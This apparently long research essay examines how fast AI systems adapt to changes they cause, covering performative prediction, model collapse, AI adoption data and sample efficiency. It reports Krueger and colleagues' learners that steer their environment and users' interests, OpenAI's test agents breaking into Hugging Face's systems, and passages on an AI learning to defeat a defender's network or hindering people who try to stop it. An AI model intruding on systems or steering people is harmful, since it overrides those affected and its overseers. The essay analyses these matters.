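When people respond strategically, a learner that always adapts quickly may also give up the advantage of committing to a policy. Perdomo and colleagues treat lending as a game in which the bank moves first by publishing a classifier, and applicants then adjust their finances to suit it. The bank's best classifier accounts for those adjustments in advance. But the bank moves first only if it keeps a classifier long enough for applicants to respond. If it retrains every night while applicants change their finances over years, the bank responds to them, and they could plan around its next correction.

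### Strong reactions without runaway

Two papers from 2026 show that retraining can settle even under strong feedback, if one accepts a weaker result. Farina and Perdomo study "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. (This standard is easier to match than the previous section's oracle, which could choose a new action every period.) They prove that for any such algorithm with bounded losses, choosing at random among all the models it has produced is performatively stable on average. They assume nothing about how the world reacts, and the data may depend on every model deployed so far.

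In the world that jumps at ½, a learner that retrains on its whole history, instead of on the latest round alone, predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching ½. No fixed prediction would have done better on the data it saw. Yet the outcome is always 0 or 1, so the learner ends up wrong by about ½ every time.

The video platform with *e* = 1.2 can also be stable in this sense. If it can only predict between 0 and 10 minutes, its predictions climb to 10, where people watch for 13 minutes. The platform is off by 3 minutes, but it stays at 10 because no allowed prediction is closer. The theorem therefore rules out endless instability but doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

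The result also covers several learners that affect one another's data. Earlier theory required the squares of the learners' ratios, *ε*·*β*/*γ*, to add up to less than 1, so 100 learners with equal ratios would each have needed a ratio below 0.1. Farina and Perdomo need no such limit, provided that every learner runs a no-regret algorithm.

Hardt instead adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of strength *δ*, each retraining changes the prediction from *θ* to (1 + *e*·*θ*)/(1 + *δ*). If *e* is 1.2 and *δ* is 1, the predictions run 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 and approach 1.25. People then watch for 2.5 minutes, so the prediction is half the true figure. But a video with twice the merit gets twice the prediction, which is enough if the platform only wants to rank videos. This works when placement affects all videos equally. If it doesn't, the ranking can be wrong, since a video with a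 merit of 1 minute and an *e* of 1.6 would get the same prediction, 2.5, as one with a merit of 2 and an *e* of 1.2.

Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to work out *e* in this simple setting. When *e* is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the platform predicts 0, 1 and 1.5. The second step is half the size of the first, so the platform can infer that *e* is 0.5 and jump straight to 2. The platform has to know the form of the reaction to do this, and the method fails if the reaction changes over time.

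Similar feedback occurs in language models, because some of the text developers collect for training comes from earlier models. Suppose a share *λ* of each new training set is output from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. Hardt proves that the difference between the model's predictions and the human text is multiplied by *λ* in each generation. If 90% of the text is generated, the difference halves in about seven generations, and if all of it is generated, the model does not change.

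Keeping all the old data makes this correction much slower. If developers add the same amount of text to the pool in every generation, and 10% of each addition is human text, the remaining error falls as the number of generations to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many generations. Even so, any constant share of fresh human text eventually brings the model back to the human distribution.

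These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. Hardt recounts earlier work in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lost parts of the original distribution, an effect often called model collapse. The calculation also treats human writing as fixed. If people start to write like the models whose output they read, new human text shifts too, and the model no longer converges on a standard independent of itself.

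### Learners that gain by steering

In the coin example, the best forecaster changes the coin to make it easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for such gains, since it treats the latest data as fixed. Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the training method could make a learner exploit them.

In their first test, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the right answer is always zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in exchange for smaller ones later. In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its immediate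 reward, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations, even though the goal each was trained on had not changed. A learner that happened to cooperate had collected the benefits by the time of selection, so it scored well and was copied.

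Some failures appeared even when selection took place after every step, so selection over a longer period was not the only cause. Simple Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, also failed in three of five runs with no selection at all, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous turn too, so Q-learning credits the current action with a reward that came from the earlier one.

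The researchers also built a simple news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic makes that type of user more interested in it, and users become less likely to return when the top article doesn't match their interests. Over 20 trials, the recommender with population-based training became accurate sooner than the ordinary one. It also changed its audience faster and changed users' interests more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

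The simulation had these shifts built in, so it can't show how often real recommenders cause them. It does show that the training method affected their size. Among learners of equal accuracy, population-based training produced larger shifts above about 60% accuracy and smaller ones below that. In this simulation, only the stronger learners benefited from steering. Their higher scores overstated their general skill, though, because a uniform audience is easier to predict.

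Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit the next. In the two small tests, this reduced the undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, though agents in one setting still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

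## How fast do AI systems change their surroundings in practice?

There is little direct evidence of how strongly the world reacts to a model, so the nearest substitute is how much and how quickly the surroundings of real AI systems have changed. The pace varies greatly with scale. A language model can make its own input worse within a few dozen replies, while the share of American firms that use AI has been growing by less than one percentage point a month.

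### Within a single task

A language model working on a long task usually has its own earlier answers in its context, so every answer changes the input for the next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when some of those answers are wrong. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69.

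Long inputs can make a model less accurate whatever they contain, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. They inserted false histories and chose what share of the earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too did worse after a history with errors.

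The researchers marked each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The task therefore stayed the same while the input changed, which makes this a covariate shift that the model caused itself. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the model is continuing its text in the most likely way, as it learned to do in pretraining, and a text full of errors probably continues with another error. If so, the model may still be able to add but be doing something else, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

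The effect also depends on training. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns helped the other models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add at most six.

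Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one on web shopping. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study in which models that went wrong during a conversation did not recover.

An agent running a business has more ways to create problems for itself. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model manages a simulated vending machine by sending emails, researching products and directing a second agent to restock the machine and set prices. Each action moves the simulated clock forward, and the model has to work with the stock it ordered. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the problem to a network of machines in which every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five language-model agents tested did worse than a fixed inventory rule.

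That result doesn't show how much of the agents' trouble came from their own earlier mistakes. An agent that orders badly on the first day and one that gets confused by its own bad orders a month later can end up with the same score. Having each agent take over a business from a competent manager would help to tell these cases apart, much as the false histories did for addition.

### Within a company

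In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before they are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

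AI probably caused only part of that increase. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and with coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods gave an average gain from adoption of only 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support, although the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

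The AI tools' surroundings changed considerably during this time. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. Total volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing the code grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

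Together, these figures imply that the number of changes tripled while the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew only about 1.7 times. Human feedback may also be falling behind code changes in open-source software, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI closed without explicit review.

He and colleagues found no sign that the changed surroundings made the tools worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise, and the gain from AI grew the longer developers used it. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The tools therefore seem to have helped most in the company's newest code, although that code also uses more modern technology. Several stronger models came out during the study, which could have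 hidden some damage.

A single project can change much faster. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Bun belongs to Anthropic, where he works, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, agents working in parallel rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. None of the new code compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 errors took roughly another 12 hours. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the whole translation took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand.

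Anthropic included the Rust version of Bun in its coding agent, Claude Code, from June 17. Sumner wrote that it started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was intended, since a good port preserves what a program does. In 11 days, the port replaced almost all of the code that Bun's developers work on while changing almost nothing that its users see. Rust is also much more widely used than Zig, so the new code may be more familiar to the model than the old code was.

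### When people respond

Unlike code, people resist when an AI system acts against them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The date comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026), The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

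| Date in 2026 | Days after the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | 0 | Intrusion at Hugging Face |
| July 16 | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| July 20 | 9 | OpenAI realises that an incident it is investigating is the same one |
| July 21 | 10 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | 46 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish an independent analysis |

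Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an openly available AI model. Hugging Face therefore changed the agents' surroundings within days, while finding out who was responsible took more than a week and a full public account took more than six weeks. A system that could learn only when its developers retrained it would probably be unprepared for Hugging Face's initial response. A system that learned from its context would have a better chance of adapting in time, because it can take many actions in two days.

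These dates show how fast the reaction was, but not how much harder it made a similar intrusion. One incident can't establish a typical speed, and reaction times are recorded only for incidents that somebody detected.

### Across the economy

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. The share that said they used it rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending on October 4, 2026, according to a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That is an increase of about 0.7 percentage points a month. An earlier series rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The two series aren't directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. The old question covered only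 AI used to produce goods or services, while the new one covers any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Counting every firm equally understates the share of people who work at firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

Firms also report much of this change in advance. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Actual use turned out to be only slightly higher. A system that had to keep up with this trend could have learned a good deal about it by asking firms what they expected to do.

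Firms can use AI without changing much, though. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business programme, a group that does not represent small firms in general. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce.

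### Where the activity goes

Software is the best place to see how activity turns into change, because each stage of production is recorded publicly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of a developer who has adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

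| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The apparent increase in activity depends heavily on the measure. Commits, near the top of this table, rise by 180%, but releases, near the bottom, rise by only 30%.

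Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that more of one can replace very little of the other. If the previous stage produces *x* times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

(0.75·*x*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3).

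As *x* grows without limit, this approaches 1.59, so even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Applying the formula again for each later stage gives increases of 32%, 20%, 14% and finally 9% for releases.

That 9% limit applies only to AI that just writes code, such as the autocomplete that Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to. Newer agents exceed the model's predictions because they also handle later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If AI also takes over review, as it largely did at the company that He and colleagues studied, more of the activity could get through.

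Finished software still needs users. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the additional apps reach almost nobody. The share alone doesn't prove that, because if releases doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps that reached ten ratings would still have risen by a third. The flat total is better evidence, although people may need more time to find the new apps.

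Physical work and law can also hold back change. Stock in *AutoVend*'s warehouse earns nothing until somebody drives it to a machine, and an AI that can write a permit application in a minute still has to wait for the permit. There are few measurements like Demirer and colleagues' for either, so it is unclear whether the drop from activity to results is closer to a factor of two or a hundred.

Such delays slow both the changes a system causes and the evidence it learns from. A developer can't know whether users like an app until people use it. In the tracking model, slowing the drift and the readings by the same factor leaves the error unchanged. Slow adoption therefore helps a slow learner only where it can get feedback before its effects arrive, for example by testing its work before release.

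### One system or many

For any single AI system, most of the change that AI causes in the economy seems to come from outside it. By early 2026, about a year after its release, Claude Code accounted for more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub projects. Demirer and colleagues think the true share is higher, since many developers submit its work under their own names. If the recorded share is roughly right, about 95% of commits came from elsewhere. A single Claude Code session contributes almost none of the total, and it couldn't slow the change by doing less.

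Unlike a single session, Anthropic could learn from many sessions together, because it supplies them all. Some of the change that counts as outside drift for one session counts as induced change for the company, because its other sessions caused it. How much change "the system" in premise 2 causes therefore depends heavily on whether the term means one running copy or every copy of a model.

The share of change that an AI system causes itself is clearest within a single task. Sinha and colleagues controlled the errors in a model's history, so they know exactly what effect those errors had. At the company He and colleagues studied, labels show that AI wrote most of the new code, but the data don't record which model each developer used. The Census figures combine all AI products in the country, and they count users of AI rather than its effects. There is no good measurement of how much any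 one AI system has changed the economy, or of how much people's reactions have changed the conditions it works in.

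## How much experience do AI systems need compared with humans?

The speed of learning in premise 3 depends partly on sample efficiency, which is very low in AI systems by the usual measure. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens has processed about 250,000 times as much language as a young adult.

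Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's previous sixteen years as relevant experience. Those years contain roughly 90,000 waking hours, about 4,500 times the driving practice, so leaving them out would raise the ratio from thousands to millions.

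People often reply that such comparisons are between an educated person and an untrained network. On this view, teenagers learn to drive quickly because they already know about objects, momentum and other people's intentions, and a network that started with the same knowledge would learn quickly too. People who hold this view also point to the richness of the human senses, the size of the brain and the low price of text. If they are right, much of the gap should disappear for systems that are already trained, which are the systems premise 3 is about.

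### Evolution, the senses and money

People might owe their head start to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (three billion letters at two bits each come to only about 0.75 gigabytes), while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. So evolution can't have supplied anything like a pretrained model, but it could have supplied a good learning rule, a rough wiring plan and drives such as curiosity, which might all fit in very little space. Patel suggests that evolution found the brain's loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces) and the settings of its learning process. If so, the human advantage lies more in how people learn than in stored knowledge, and more pretraining won't necessarily give AI systems the same way of learning.

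The senses also supply data that a count of words leaves out. Patel estimates that including them would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 50 billion, the model trained on 50 trillion tokens has had a thousand times as much data as the person, rather than 250,000 times as much.

However, Patel doubts that this extra data explains human intelligence, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else. Blindness is probably the stronger test, since vision supplies most of the data that reaches the brain. People who are both deaf and blind receive even less sensory data, and some have become accomplished scholars and writers. But there are few such people, and their histories differ. Helen Keller, the best known, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old.

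This is good evidence against the idea that people learn quickly because they see and hear so much. It is weaker evidence on whether the kind of data matters. A blind child still handles things, moves around and asks questions, so she can look for the information she lacks, whereas a language model can't choose what text it gets during pretraining.

Developers have also had little reason to use data efficiently while text from the internet was cheap. Patel himself says that a company can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient" when it trains a model, because it does so once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Some methods may get more out of each example, but nobody has bothered to use them on a large scale.

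Robotics is a problem for this explanation. Demonstrations of physical work are expensive, and a robot that could learn from a few of them would be very valuable, so developers have a strong incentive to use less data. Yet according to Patel, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours.

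A fairer test for driving would also give the AI system years of experience before its first lesson. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of eighteen years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours at the wheel. If any known method could produce a competent driver this way, car companies would have good reason to use it. No such driver has appeared, which suggests that today's methods lack something besides prior knowledge. This evidence is weak, though, because the driving program has to run on a computer inside the car, and a model big enough to hold eighteen years of general knowledge may not fit.

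### Taking the head start away

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a platform game in which players fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They then drew other versions that hid familiar clues but kept the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, knowing the controls but not the goal.

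| How the game looked | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn as misleading pictures, such as spikes as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the third row, with every platform in a different colour | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks all over the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
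| All clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With all these clues hidden, people took eleven times as long, and their paths through the level looked almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since the people who quit are unlikely to have been the fastest.

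Misleading pictures slowed players more than plain blocks did, so false knowledge hurt them more than having none. In another small game, 30 people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A concept shift is therefore dangerous for people too, and an AI system that made the world unrecognisable would also slow down the people trying to stop it.

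The comparison with a machine gives less support to the view that knowledge explains the gap. The main game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a simpler one. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures disguised the clues. A reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million with or without the disguise. Hiding the clues therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even 20 minutes of play in the harder game, at the same rate, comes to only about 60,000 key presses.

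People playing the disguised games still knew many things the agent didn't, including that objects fall, that the left arrow usually moves you left, and that games have goals. The researchers themselves struggled to play the game after they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Researchers can't test an adult who has no prior knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 600-fold gap comes from knowledge and how much from a better way of learning. The agent also dates from 2018, and learning algorithms have improved since.

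### Would a bigger model need less data?

Bigger models need less data to reach the same performance, so the size of the brain could also explain part of the gap. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain against roughly 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. (Whether a synapse is worth one weight is anyone's guess.) Scaling laws give an estimate of how much the extra size would help. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

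loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite data.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N*·*D*. For a fixed budget, the best split between weights and data is the one where a 1% increase in either lowers the loss equally. This requires

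*α*·*A*/*N*^*α* = *β*·*B*/*D*^*β*,

so the size term is *β*/*α* times the data term, and the two add up to (1 + *β*/*α*)·*B*/*D*^*β*.

Now let the model grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to fill the space it leaves without making the loss any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss as before, then

*B*/*D*′^*β* = (1 + *β*/*α*)·*B*/*D*^*β*, and therefore *D*/*D*′ = (1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*).

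*A*, *B* and *E* cancel out, so the saving is the same however large the original model was. With the constants from the Chinchilla paper, an infinitely large model needs 8.5 times less data than the original.

Those constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the original constants fit the data poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants lower the saving to 7.1.

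The formula also wrongly assumes that extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one, because it simply adds the two terms. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that data and model size each become more useful as the other grows. It raises the sum of the two terms to a power *k*, which is well below 1 in the paper's main data. On the paper's own training runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of the largest models with the most data from about 5% to 0.7%. The power doesn't affect the calculation above, because equal losses still require equal sums inside the bracket, but the fitted *α* and *β* do change. The table applies the formula to the constants from both papers. "Farseer" is an earlier public collection of training runs, and "SK-Grid" is the collection produced for *Skaling*.

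| Training runs and formula | *α* | *β* | Data saved by an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Farseer, terms added | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Farseer, with the power *k* | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| SK-Grid, terms added | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| SK-Grid, with the power *k* | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

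Patel says that the data saving is a factor of about 10 and that other constants would not change the basic result. These fits support him. A model with as many weights as the brain has synapses would save even less data than an infinitely large one. Under the corrected fit, a model 20 times larger needs about a quarter as much data.

The ceiling of about ten assumes that the starting model has the best split between model size and training data. Companies often train a smaller model on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If a model has had 20 times the optimal amount of data for its size, the corrected fit implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 49 times less data. That is still far smaller than the gap of 250,000, but it would be a large part of the thousandfold gap that remains after counting what humans take in through their senses.

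Any such number is also a long extrapolation, because the brain combines an enormous network with very little data, and few training runs do. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight out of their main fit because the losses were far higher than the formula would predict. Nobody knows why they were so high. If very large models generally do badly on very little data, extra size would save less data than the table suggests.

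These laws also describe one way of training, usually a single pass through fresh text. A learner can go over the same data several times without waiting for new data, and Videau and colleagues mention an extension of the law that treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text. A better algorithm could also change all the constants in the laws. The scaling calculation shows that size alone can't explain the gap, but other changes might still close it.

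### Two hours of Atari

Better algorithms have already made a big difference in video games. A benchmark called Atari 100k gives a program 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. A score of 0 means playing no better than at random, and 1 matches the average human. According to *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the human players learned the games under the same limits.

EfficientZero became the first program to beat the human on both the mean (1.90) and the median (1.16) after two hours of play. DQN, a well-known earlier program, had reached a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96, but it learned from 500 times as much play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). That is a much larger reduction in data than any in the scaling table. Neither program knew anything about the games beforehand, so the gain came from a better method of learning.

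Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29. The mean is flattering, since two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, supply about 40% of the total. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and some of its failures were complete:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 100 | 69,571 |
| Seaquest | 1,974 | 42,055 |
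| Alien | 1,558 | 7,128 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. People can guess the goal from the picture, but a program that starts by moving at random will almost certainly never get across in two hours, so it gets no reward to learn from. DyMoDreamer solved the problem by making its agent's moves far less random in this one game, which in effect supplied a human guess about how to play. An AI system in unfamiliar conditions could have the same problem if success takes a long sequence of correct steps and it gets no sign of progress along the way.

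Progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed since then. DyMoDreamer reached a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 1.10 for a single model that plays all the games, which is harder than training a separate model for each. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports a score of 1,183 on Alien, which is lower than EfficientZero V2's and only a sixth of the human score.

AI agents can need a lot of computing to learn from little play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that retraining published Atari agents on a single graphics card took between 4 and 150 hours per game, depending on the agent. The slowest agent needs about six days to learn from two hours of play. More hardware could shorten that, but a person has finished learning when the two hours end, except perhaps for some learning during sleep that night.

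Patel doubts that language models have made any comparable gain, partly because competitors catch up so quickly. He argues that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months because competitors can copy training data by querying a public model. They can't copy training tricks that way, so he reasons that catching up would take longer if tricks had driven most of the progress. This argument is suggestive at best, since good tricks might also spread within a few months as researchers publish their methods and change employers.

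### One more skill

None of these comparisons quite fits premise 3. The Atari programs start with no knowledge, and developers finish pretraining on trillions of tokens before they release a system. When the world changes, a trained system still has most of what it learned, so its adaptation speed depends on how much more experience it needs to learn one new thing.

Patel thinks even this amount is far larger for AI systems than for people. He writes that an AI model, even after pretraining, needs a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. He claims that teaching a model each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and grading guides and explain their reasoning. As evidence, he cites job listings at companies that sell training data, including one for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

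He gives no source for the number of experts. Job listings show how much data companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company that sells one model to millions of customers wants it to handle every odd kind of Word file reliably. That could take hundreds of experts, even if a few examples were enough to produce a decent first document. He also leaves out in-context learning, which needs no experts.

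To measure this directly, researchers would teach the same unfamiliar skill to a trained model and a group of educated adults, then count the examples each needed to reach the same level. They would have to test learning in context and learning by updating weights separately, because the results could easily differ a hundredfold. As of 2026, no published study seems to do all of this, so Patel's figure of hundreds of experts is best treated as a guess at what such a study would find.

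If the guess is roughly right, a trained system needs a hundred times as much new experience as a person. In the tracking model, such a learner can tolerate only a hundredth of the drift for the same error, unless it also gets a hundred times as many readings. Deployed systems can sometimes collect that many. A driving skill that takes a person 20 hours to learn would take the system 2,000 hours of driving, which a fleet of 1,000 cars collects in two hours. Training on that data would take longer than collecting it, but the need for more experience would hardly matter.

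An AI system trying to learn how one particular company defends its network can't make a hundred independent attempts, because the company responds to the early ones. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, a second attempt would have met a defender who was expecting it. Running more copies may just make the chances to learn run out sooner, and a system that needs a hundred tries where a person needs one may never get them.

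## How quickly do current models master an unfamiliar environment?

Patel's hundreds of experts produce material for changing a model's weights. A model can also learn a new task from its context while its weights stay fixed. Researchers have compared this kind of learning with people's by giving models and people the same unfamiliar games and counting their moves. In March 2026 the best models could hardly play one set of these games. By September a model with a good memory needed fewer moves than people did.

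### Learning with fixed weights

A language model turns each token of its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. In an attention layer, the model uses its weights to compare the current token with earlier ones and copies in information from those that match. If the input records that a player touched a red square and died, the activations for the next move can represent that fact, and the model can avoid red squares.

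One explanation of why this works is that the model is doing implicit inference. To predict text well, it has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and it can infer the rules of a game in the same way. Suppose the model's weights initially favour a rival rule over the true one by a million to one, and each move's result is four times as likely under the true rule. After ten moves the odds are about even, since 4¹⁰ is roughly a million. After fifteen they are about a thousand to one in favour of the true rule. If the starting odds had been a thousand to one against the true rule, five moves would have made them about even. A strange rule therefore takes more moves to learn than a familiar one, but not many more, unless the model initially gives it zero probability, in which case the model can never learn it.

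On another account, training teaches the model a learning procedure that then runs in its activations. A small calculation shows that attention can do this. Suppose 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and the task is to predict what goes with 3. An ordinary learning program could fit a line by adjusting its slope. If the slope starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on squared error (the usual way to train weights) sets it to the step size times (1·2 + 2·4). With a step size of 1/5, the slope is 2 and the answer is 6. A simplified attention layer multiplies the new input, 3, by each earlier input and uses the products to weight the earlier answers. With the same factor of 1/5, that gives (3·1·2 + 3·2·4)/5, which is also 6, so the layer gets the result of a training step without changing any weights.

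These accounts are compatible, since a learned procedure can carry out inference. They differ on tasks unlike anything in training, where choosing among known possibilities would fail but a general procedure for fitting rules might still work. The calculation shows that attention could run such a procedure, but it doesn't show that large language models do.

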